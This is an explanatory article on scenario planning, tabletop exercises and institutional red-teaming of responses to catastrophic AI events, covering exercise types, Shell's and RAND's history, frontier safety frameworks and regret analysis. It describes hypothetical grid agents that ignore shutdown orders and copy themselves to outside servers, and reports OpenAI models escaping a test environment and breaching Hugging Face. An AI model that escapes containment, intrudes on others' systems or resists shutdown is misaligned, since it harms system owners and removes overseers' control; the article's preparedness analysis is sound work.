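# Scenario planning and red-teaming of institutional responses to catastrophic AI events

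## What are scenario planning, tabletop exercises and institutional red-teaming?

Scenario planning, tabletop exercises and institutional red-teaming are methods organisations use to examine in advance how they would cope with a crisis. Armed forces, emergency services and oil companies have relied on them for decades. Since the late 2010s researchers, and later governments, have applied them to disasters that artificial intelligence might cause or make possible. This work tests institutions such as ministries, companies and regulators, or the links between them. Assessing whether a particular AI model is dangerous is a separate task with its own methods.

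Scenario planning means working out several contrasting futures in detail and testing plans against each, rather than relying on one forecast. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an invented crisis without deploying real staff or equipment. In institutional red-teaming, an organisation assigns a group to find how its plans, assumptions or procedures would fail.

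### One power cut, three methods

Suppose a regional electricity company has handed much of its grid control to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. One January evening the agents start disconnecting substations, and 400,000 homes lose power. Operators order the agents to stop, but the disconnections continue. Nobody in the control room knows whether a software update went wrong, an intruder has hijacked the agents, or the agents are pursuing a goal nobody gave them.

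The company's strategists could turn this into written scenarios. In one, the agents have malfunctioned and engineers switch them off within the hour. In another, a foreign state has hijacked them and has also broken into three neighbouring utilities. In a third, the software has copied itself to outside servers and returns each time the engineers remove it. The strategists then take a decision the company actually faces, such as a proposal to halve the control-room staff, and ask how it would turn out in each scenario, without having to decide which scenario is most likely. A contract that lets the software supplier shut the agents down remotely would help a good deal in the first scenario but hardly at all in the third. Keeping people who can work the switches by hand would help in all three.

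That last feature separates scenario planning from a forecast told as a story, though people call both "scenarios". *AI 2027*, a narrative about the arrival of superhuman AI, has two endings, but its writers call it their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". A planner could still use it as one of several possible futures.

For a tabletop exercise, the company would put perhaps fifteen people in a room for a morning, including the head of the control room, a lawyer, a press officer, an engineer from the supplier and someone from the energy ministry. A facilitator describes the first half-hour of the blackout and asks what each of them would do. The facilitator then introduces an inject, a new piece of information that moves the crisis on, such as news that the supplier has found the same fault in another country. At this point the participants may discover that the company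 expects the ministry to order the supplier's connection cut, while the ministry expects the company to do it. A written scenario could easily miss this, because one author would have written both organisations' parts. Afterwards someone writes an after-action report on what happened and what should change.

A red team would start from the company's existing playbook, the document that lays out who does what in a blackout, with instructions to break it. Its members might notice that the supplier's emergency number is stored only on a server that the agents control. They might find that just two managers can authorise manual operation and that both are away in the same week every January. If the company allows it, they ring the emergency line at three in the morning to see who picks up. A tabletop group tries to make the plan work and learns from where it struggles; the red team assumes that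 the plan will fail and looks for the cheapest way to bring that about. (In AI companies "red-teaming" usually means attacking a model to draw out harmful behaviour. Here the target is the plan.)

A wargame is similar to a tabletop exercise, but it has opposing or competing teams whose decisions change what happens next. The utility's tabletop would have been a wargame if a second team had played the intruder and chosen where to strike after each of the utility's moves. Practitioners use the terms loosely. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an account of AI crisis exercises at the American research organisation RAND, describes two-hour tabletops that have also been called "games".

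### The ladder of exercises

Emergency managers rank exercises on a scale that runs from discussion to the use of real vehicles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the standard American version, which has seven types. The first four in the table below consist of discussion, and the other three involve action in real time.

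| Exercise | What people do | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans, powers and procedures | Very little; it gives everyone the same starting knowledge |
| Workshop | Draft something together, such as a procedure or a mutual aid agreement | Whether the parties can agree on a text |
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented crisis | Whether people understand the plan and their own part in it, and where it has gaps |
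| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in two or more teams, and face the consequences | Which decisions matter most, and how a strategy fares once others react |
| Drill | Carry out one procedure for real | Whether a single function in a single organisation meets a set standard |
| Functional exercise | Manage the crisis in real time, usually with only simulated movement of crews and equipment | Whether command, coordination and staff work hold up under crisis conditions |
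| Full-scale exercise | Send real people and equipment from several agencies | Whether the agencies can work together on the ground, and what resources they lack |

More realistic exercises take more planning and training time. In FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, seminars take the least and full-scale exercises the most. FEMA recommends a multi-year programme in which each exercise builds on the one before.

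Exercises change most between the game and the drill, when participants go from saying what they would do to doing at least some of it. At a tabletop, the utility's head of control can say that her crews would have the substations on manual switching within twenty minutes, and the discussion moves on unless someone in the room knows better. A drill would time one crew making the switch at one substation. A functional exercise would staff the company's real emergency rooms for a day while controllers fed in events from a timed list, but the repair crews' movements would only be simulated. In a full-scale exercise, the crews and the police would actually drive out.

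FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes between basic and advanced tabletop exercises. In a basic tabletop, the situation stays fixed and the players work through a list of problems. In an advanced one, pre-scripted messages alter the situation during play, and the scenario incorporates the players' decisions. FEMA says that tabletops can "validate plans and procedures", which is true in a limited sense. The discussion can show that a plan is coherent and that people know their roles, but it can't show whether the emergency phones work during a power cut.

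An organisation preparing for an AI crisis might also have to begin low on the ladder because drills, in FEMA's doctrine, require clearly defined plans and people who already know them. For some AI crises, such plans are only now being developed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports that the most directly relevant work on responding to AI systems outside human control had all appeared within about a year. A ministry without written procedures can still hold a tabletop exercise to find out which ones it needs.

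### What counts as a catastrophic AI event

A catastrophic AI event is one in which AI causes or enables harm on a national or global scale. The harm can come from misuse, accident or loss of control.

Misuse means people using AI to cause harm more easily, and planners worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition it cites, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, and experts are still unsure how much the difficulty of getting materials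 holds novices back.

AI systems can cause harm by accident when they invent facts, write faulty code or give bad advice. Agents make such errors more dangerous because they act by themselves, which leaves people less time to step in. An ordinary error can become a catastrophe if it happens somewhere critical or in many places at once.

Loss of control needs a more careful definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the term for cases that meet two conditions: nobody controls what one or several general-purpose AI systems are doing, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition rules out a great deal. A chatbot that threatens a user has behaved in a way that no one intended, but its developer can still change it or turn it off. For the real thing, three factors would have to coincide:

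- the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown
- they would need a propensity to use that ability harmfully, whether because someone directed them to or because training had left them with goals their developers did not intend
- people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity, such as in cloud computing or on a power grid

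Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report, which covers evidence from before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at that time could not cause loss of control as it defines the term. However, one chapter of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is titled "The Hugging Face hack demonstrates real-world loss of control". Whether such an incident meets the report's definition depends on how hard it was to regain control.

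Gruetzemacher adopts the same definition and divides the "extremely costly" cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, the AI works against its overseers and adapts to whatever they try, so responders need a planned series of escalating measures, up to shutting down networks or power. An accidental case arises from how systems interact. For example, trading or grid agents might react to one another faster than any person can follow. Breaking the connection between the agents stops this, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. His accidental category also includes gradual loss of control, in which a society relies on AI more and more until it can no longer do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that separately as "passive" loss of control and concentrates on the active kind.

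These categories would be harder to tell apart during a real event. The operators in the power-cut example cannot tell an accident from a hijacking or a rogue system, and the right response differs for each. Smith and colleagues built this uncertainty into their scenario. Players first face a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, water and power systems, with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. They learn only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out.

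### Where the methods came from

Wargames go back to Prussia in the late 18th century, but political wargames, which include diplomats and heads of government as well as generals, developed at RAND in the mid-1950s. Two divisions there built rival versions of a "Cold War Game", and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both from the archives. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' version. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied them both. Players never used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' version, which was far more realistic and which they found exhausting. Its model spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. The article attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of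 their decisions and grow cautious. That is plausible, though the games also had different rules and players. They produced opposite results despite covering the same subject in the same building and years, which is a reason for caution when reading the after-action report of a modern exercise.

*A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure RAND produced to promote its own gaming work, credits a 1961 RAND game with the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

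Scenario planning also has roots at RAND, where the defence analyst Herman Kahn began telling short stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the business magazine strategy+business. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) uses archival records to trace how companies took up the technique from the late 1960s. The oil company Shell became the best-known user. Pierre Wack, who helped found Shell's scenario work, held that forecasts tend to fail when a company needs them most, at the moment of a major shift. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) presents the method as the company's alternative to looking for better forecasters.

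After the Cold War, RAND devised a compact crisis exercise called "The Day After". Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) used it in *"The Day After..." Study* to explore nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. Teams read that someone had used a nuclear weapon against the United States, an ally or a third country, and had to work out a policy response. RAND's AI exercises still follow this pattern.

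AI became a subject of these exercises in the late 2010s, at first through role-play among researchers and students of policy. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, in which players acted as presidents, ministers and heads of technology companies. Official exercises followed in June 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop with industry on AI security incidents. By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions based on nine AI crisis scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND has also run exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in its *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

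### Why people rehearse

Smith and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by one common definition AI that can perform every intellectual task a human can, could have very large effects, but that nobody can predict their form in any detail. They therefore think the US government is unlikely to deal with these effects mainly through rules made beforehand, and that policy will more probably develop in response to crises and specific incidents. The government can still prepare by working out which facts it would need, which capabilities it lacks and which playbooks nobody has written. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly says that the tools and plans for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives".

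The first step is a disputable prediction about politics. A legislature might act early, and the exercises are no evidence that it won't. But the conclusion holds even if governments regulate well, because good rules don't prevent every disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that safeguards have limits and will probably fail to stop some incidents, so societies need to be able to absorb the shock and recover. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they already know the country can live through one.

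Avin and colleagues draw on the scholar Edward Parson's conditions for when role-play suits a problem. The outcome has to depend on several parties whose decisions affect one another, the options have to be ambiguous or poorly known, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. The blackout meets all three conditions, which is a reason to prepare for it with an exercise rather than, say, give a well-staffed committee a year to write the playbook. The utility's best move depends on what the supplier, the ministry and perhaps an attacker do next, and nobody has a settled list of options. A committee drawn from the utility alone would have to guess how the others would act, and it would probably assume that they behave as the plan requires.

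## How does rehearsing a response differ from testing a model?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including whether it can do anything dangerous. Evaluators might give the model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves. An exercise can start from a result like that and examine how people respond to it.

| | Capability evaluation | Response exercise |
|---|---|---|
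| Under test | A model, with whatever tools the evaluators give it | A plan, and the organisations that would carry it out |
| Participants | Engineers and subject experts, often at the developer | The people who would make the decisions, such as executives, officials, lawyers and press officers |
| Failure | The model has a dangerous ability, or has one that the evaluators miss | People act too late or at cross purposes, or lack the authority or information to act at all |
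| Repeatability | Fairly high: staff can rerun the same tasks on many models | Low: groups play differently, and nobody can meet the same crisis fresh twice |
| Decision it informs | Whether to go on training, add safeguards or release | Which powers, contacts and procedures to set up before a crisis |

"Failure" is ambiguous in both cases. A model that solves every hacking problem has done well at the task, but the result is bad news. In an exercise, a morning of confusion may be the most useful result, because it happened before it could hurt anyone.

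Evaluation scores are less exact than they look. A model may do better with better tools or prompts, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Still, another laboratory with the same model and the same tasks should get roughly the same score. Exercises are not repeatable in this way, as RAND's two Cold War games showed when they produced opposite results.

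Some facts about a developer matter in a crisis but don't affect its models' test scores. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company's models would score the same either way, but a plan that sends alarming results to a particular team works only if the team exists and the sender knows who is in it.

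### What a red team attacks

The word "red-teaming" blurs the distinction because people apply it to different targets. OpenAI lists "human expert red-teaming" of its models among the evidence it uses to check its evaluations. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) refers to "red-teaming of governance frameworks". OpenAI has also used the verb for attacks on its research environments, the computers and networks in which it trains and tests models.

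These are different jobs, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A developer can truthfully announce that outside experts red-teamed its new model for six weeks even if nobody has ever checked whether the emergency contact at the energy ministry still works there.

### The 48 hours after a score

OpenAI's tests of Astra, an unreleased model, in early August 2026 show how much an evaluation can settle. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it told the public the next day in *Responding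 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

"Could not rule out" meant only that the model might have met the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a low evaluation score can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it is above. The company ran more tests, and on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

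OpenAI acted before it was certain, pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, extending its monitoring and promising to work with government agencies on testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. But Astra was an easy case in one respect, because it had no customers, so OpenAI could restrict it without asking anyone.

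Suppose instead that a developer has been selling a model for two months. Its evaluators retest the model with better tools, and at six on a Thursday evening they find that it crosses the cyber threshold.

On Thursday night, the evaluators tell their manager, who wakes the chief executive, who asks the lawyers whether the law requires a report. The answer may be unclear. OpenAI's framework, for example, ties external reporting to safety incidents, and a test score is not obviously an incident, since nobody has broken into anything. The company could call the government anyway, but it may not know which agency to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which evaluations show that a system is dangerous, and worried employees don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The paper's proposed remedies include a hotline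 staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency and a clearer division of duties among agencies. Power companies and banks would want a warning too, but each extra call makes a leak more likely.

**Who may act on Friday morning?** Someone at the company needs the authority to stop a product that earns money, on evidence that may amount to "we cannot rule it out". OpenAI has a rule for a related situation, in which its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is useful because an unresolved disagreement ends in a pause. But the rule concerns a model's behaviour inside the company, and our developer has a bad score and a product already on sale. Somani and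 colleagues found in 2025 that the industry's safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

**Who can suspend access on Friday afternoon?** The developer can switch off its own service. Other companies may also host the model under contracts that don't cover suspension, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall the copies. Suspending access would also cut off security teams that use the model to fix the same flaws attackers would exploit. Governments may want a say too. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* describes how inaction in Congress left power over AI with the White House, while G7 leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee themselves access to advanced models.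 A government with such a guarantee would have grounds to object to a shutdown and would probably do so that afternoon.

**Who informs the public on Saturday?** With Astra, the developer informed the public. In July 2026, the victim did so first. OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then made it public the week before OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Three days after that announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

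More model testing would not help answer these four questions, even if evaluators doubled the number of hacking problems and ran each a thousand times. The answers depend on contracts, statutes and the habits of people in several organisations, who may hold different beliefs about them without knowing it. In an exercise, those people meet in one room and have to compare their beliefs.

### Why response might be undersupplied

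Mengesha argues that this neglect has a structural cause. The leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds, Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Each framework covers when one company should tighten its own precautions. Mengesha finds no triggers or procedures for problems that spread across companies or kinds of hazard. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how alarmed to be.

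Companies may leave this gap because preparedness is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. A developer that delays a release, narrows what its product may do or keeps a response team on standby bears the cost alone, while its competitors, their customers and the public share the benefit. Each company therefore does better if somebody else pays. According to Mengesha, companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment limits what they can later bargain over with regulators and rivals.

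Other fields have reduced this problem by doing some of the coordination in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an accident. Mengesha wants developers, infrastructure operators and regulators to tell one another beforehand what they would do in given scenarios, and proposes a public registry for such plans.

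### What the frameworks now say about response

The claim that developers focus on prevention is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, when the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. By the time Astra reached that level, the company had a threshold and some general commitments, and it designed many of the specific controls over the following weeks.

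The incident section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging how severe an event is and notifying internal teams. Response teams investigate and contain the problem, and the company then works out whether it must report to the authorities. This is more than Mengesha's description suggests. But the section covers only what happens inside OpenAI until it sends a report. It doesn't describe what the recipient would do, how other developers would learn of the danger or whether anyone rehearses the plan.

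OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, includes guidelines for investigating incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company was still writing a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which contains the company's proposals to governments, lists incident response among the things that need strengthening.

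It is less clear whether the current policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers emergency response. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, has main headings for industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. It has no main heading for emergency response, though incident procedures could come under governance. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

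OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy legal requirements in California and the European Union. This fits Mengesha's economic argument rather well. If companies prepare too little because each bears the cost alone, an obvious remedy is a law that imposes the same cost on all of them. So far, these requirements seem to have led to internal plans and reporting, but much less planning for how several organisations would act together.

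### Does uncertainty weaken cooperation?

Mengesha's second argument for the gap draws on laboratory games about climate change. In an experiment with 500 students, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) found that when players do not know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they contribute too little to avoid crossing it, even though they would all prefer to avoid it.

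The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely.

When a group is about to reach the top of its range, where it would be safe, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the price less the €0.05 return. If the range is *R* chips wide, holding back raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which costs that player €15/*R* on average. Contributing is worthwhile only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be at most about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore hold when the range is 10 chips and collapse when it is 20.

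| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results match the prediction closely. (The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping.) Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) later found a similar pattern in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Measured against the same threshold, 90% of groups that knew its location contributed enough, compared with 30% of those that didn't. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to within 10% of the expected value, 70% did. With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 30% to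 70% could be due to chance. A short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that unknown thresholds reduce cooperation, but it also cites an experiment in which uncertainty increased cooperation when two groups interacted.

So the effect is real, at least among students with small sums at stake, but it doesn't support everything Mengesha builds on it. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when the "location or consequences" of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg report that only uncertainty about the location changes behaviour. Players in the game also pay only to prevent a disaster, not to prepare for its aftermath, so the results explain why companies might underinvest in safety generally, but not why they would neglect response in particular.

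The results are hardest to reconcile with the proposed remedy. Mengesha attributes the collapse to players' doubts about one another and suggests that transparency about plans may be enough to improve coordination a good deal. The students had that transparency, since each announced a pledge to the group before contributing, but the table shows that they broke their pledges when the range was wide. As calculated above, a player in that situation gains by holding back even if certain that everyone else will contribute. Exchanging plans helps when the parties want to keep them and need only to know what the others will do. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when parties gain by defecting, something has to enforce the agreement, as trade restrictions did in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. This evidence suggests that the penalties in Mengesha's registry, such as bonds that a company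 would forfeit if it failed to act, matter more than the disclosure.

### Prevention or preparedness?

Anyone with a fixed budget could object that preventing a disaster is better than managing one. Mengesha concedes much of this, writing that prevention "continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk". There may be no aftermath to plan for if nobody can reverse a loss of control.

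The disagreement is about where to put additional effort. Expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it does, so cutting either by a tenth reduces the loss by a tenth. Developers have already spent years reducing the probability, and cutting it by another tenth may take a lot more work. If nobody has yet worked out who can suspend a model on a Friday afternoon, reducing the damage by a tenth may take only a few meetings. This is a good argument for easy preparations against disasters that people can survive, but a poor one for moving large sums out of prevention, since Mengesha doesn't estimate what either improvement would cost.

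Planning for disaster may also make the risk seem acceptable. A board that has just seen an impressive response plan might approve a release it would otherwise have refused. Even a small effect could cancel the plan's benefit, since a plan that cuts the damage by 10% does almost no good overall if it leads people to tolerate an 11% higher chance of disaster. Mengesha acknowledges related dangers, including organisations that treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation or file plans they can't or won't carry out.

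Those dangers are a better argument against unrehearsed plans than against rehearsal. People who have watched their plan fail in an exercise are unlikely to feel reassured, although they could be if the organisers made the exercise too easy. Preparation can also strengthen prevention. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, is a response procedure that may stop a small breach from becoming a large one. Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders who know the country can survive a shutdown will order one sooner.

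### What each method needs from the other

To keep their crises realistic, exercise designers need evaluators to tell them what current models can do, how quickly and with how much help, and what the first warning would look like. Players should have to make decisions without proof that a model is dangerous, as OpenAI did when it had only "cannot rule out" to act on for 25 days, even though many invented crises would be simpler to run if they opened with proof. Government players have a further difficulty, since officials in the European exercises had no independent evaluations to check a developer's account against.

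Evaluators can use exercises to find out how officials would use their test results. A minister who hears that a model solved 80% of a set of hacking problems will probably ask which systems are at risk and whether fixes exist. If the evaluators can't answer, that helps them decide what to measure and how to report it. They can also learn whether the result reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

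Evaluators also need emergency plans. The Hugging Face breach began as a test of whether models could carry out sophisticated attacks. A laboratory that runs such a test should rehearse what it will do if the model escapes, including how it will contact the owner of any servers the model has entered.

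## How does scenario planning work, and does it improve judgement?

Scenario planning begins with a decision that somebody has to make. For example, a government with one preparedness budget for the next five years might have to choose between spending it all on defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, building general capacity that would be of some use in any crisis (such as a round-the-clock duty team, emergency powers and backup communications), and waiting. In *Exercise* (Miesing and Van Ness, 2007), a classroom version of the method, each team of students narrows a list of strategy questions to one "Big Question" before going further. A group that skips this step can easily write good stories that don't bear on any decision.

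### From one decision to several futures

The planners next list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how the decision turns out. This government's list might include how capable AI models become, how many utilities let AI agents run their controls, how well developers' safeguards hold, and whether companies that make DNA to order check their customers. A workshop can list many forces in an hour, so the planners score each one for how much it matters to the decision and how uncertain it is, then build the scenarios around the few that score high on both.

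A force that is both important and certain belongs in every scenario. For example, once a developer has published a capable model's weights, every scenario should assume that criminals can get the model.

Planners often make the scenarios contrast by taking two uncertainties, giving each two extreme values and combining them. The government might ask whether people keep control of AI agents and whether safeguards stop criminals from getting dangerous help. If both answers are yes, there is no crisis. If only control fails, rogue agents cause a crisis. If only the safeguards fail, the crisis is misuse, which the planners might split into a cyberattack and an engineered pathogen because different agencies would respond. They might leave out the combination in which both fail, to keep the number of scenarios manageable, but they should at least record this gap.

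Each scenario needs a plausible history of who did what to bring the world to that point. The planners then ask how each of the three spending plans would fare in each future. Finally, they name signposts, which are events that would show early which future is arriving. For example, reports from several utilities of agents that resist shutdown point to the rogue-agent future, while a run of suspicious orders at DNA companies points to the pathogen future.

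Practitioners vary these steps a good deal. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has written scenarios about advanced AI, cites a literature review that found no standard framework for this kind of work on technology policy.

### What happened at Shell

Shell is the method's most famous success, but Pierre Wack's own account, in *Scenarios* (1985), is franker about the failures than the legend is.

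Wack's early scenarios combined two obvious uncertainties, much as the government did above. At Shell's French company, his team crossed large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil market. The four resulting scenarios pointed to simplistic and conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole company covered a wide range of futures, and each scenario was internally consistent, but top managers still couldn't act on it. Wack concluded that such scenarios help planners understand a problem and ask better questions, but don't help anyone make decisions.

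The improvement came from separating what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack gives the analogy of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, where anyone who knows the rain has fallen can say roughly when its effects will reach each town downstream. His team considered what each oil-exporting country would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to fall, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. The team found no country with both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them, although Shell had assumed in its plans that some country would pump the oil. The team concluded that a disruption was almost inevitable and that only its timing and aftermath were uncertain.

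In September 1972 the team showed top management two families of scenarios. In the A family, the disruption came in 1975, when exporters and oil companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The B family showed what would have to happen for the world to avoid a disruption, and much of it was deliberately hard to believe. One version needed three miracles at once: enormous discoveries in every oil region, exporters happy to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity to replace lost supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of finding enough oil. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of finding enough in all three would be under 3%. Managers who expected business as usual could now see how much they were assuming.

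The real disruption arrived in the autumn of 1973. Wack says that Shell was prepared for the event but not for its timing.

It is hard to tell how much of this Shell owed to scenarios. Wack estimates that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. He thinks the 1973 set did better, but he also says that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, so it is unclear whether the scenarios or the embargo changed their minds. An earlier Shell study of the year 2000 had also predicted a sellers' market and sharp changes in price before the company tried scenario planning as a group in 1971. The scenarios seem to have helped mainly by getting managers to take seriously something the company's analysts had already worked out. They did less for outsiders. Shell briefed the governments of the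 main oil-importing countries on the coming shock and concluded that they would react only after it happened.

Harvard Business Review (2013) defends Shell's scenario planning on the grounds that it was never really about predicting the future. That answers the complaint about the wrong date, but it doesn't show whether Shell made better decisions. According to strategy+business, Shell had the same trouble as most companies in turning its scenarios into decisions. We also can't compare Shell's decisions in the 1970s with those it would have made under its old planning system.

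### Plans that do tolerably everywhere

Wack's 1973 set included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. His team considered them illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, applies similar reasoning with numbers. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures instead of asking "What will the future bring?", a question the three developers reject as unanswerable, according to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006). They look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of those futures, search for the conditions in which it fails, then adjust it and try again. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy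 Process* (Popper, 2022) applies the approach to national security.

Regret is a common measure in this work. It is the loss from a plan in a given future minus the loss from the best plan for that future. The table gives invented losses for the government's three plans, with regrets in brackets. The losses include the cost of preparations.

| Plan | Cyber misuse | Rogue agents | Engineered pathogen | No crisis | Largest regret |
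|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence only | 20 (0) | 60 (20) | 90 (40) | 10 (10) | 40 |
| General capacity | 35 (15) | 40 (0) | 50 (0) | 15 (15) | 15 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 100 (60) | 100 (50) | 0 (0) | 80 |

In a cyberattack, for example, the best plan loses 20 and waiting loses 100, so the regret of waiting is 80. General capacity is the best plan in only two of the four futures, but its regret is never more than 15. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose general capacity.

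That choice depends on the invented numbers. If cyber defences were more useful in other crises than the table assumes, the cyber-only plan might lose 50 to rogue agents and 60 to a pathogen. Its largest regret would then fall from 40 to 10, making it a better choice than general capacity.

The choice also depends on which futures the planners thought of. If they had imagined only a cyberattack or no crisis, the largest regrets would be 10 for cyber defence and 15 for general capacity, and the government would have prepared only for cyberattacks. This is probably the best argument for contrasting scenarios, because the futures that changed the choice are the ones a cyber agency would be least likely to think of.

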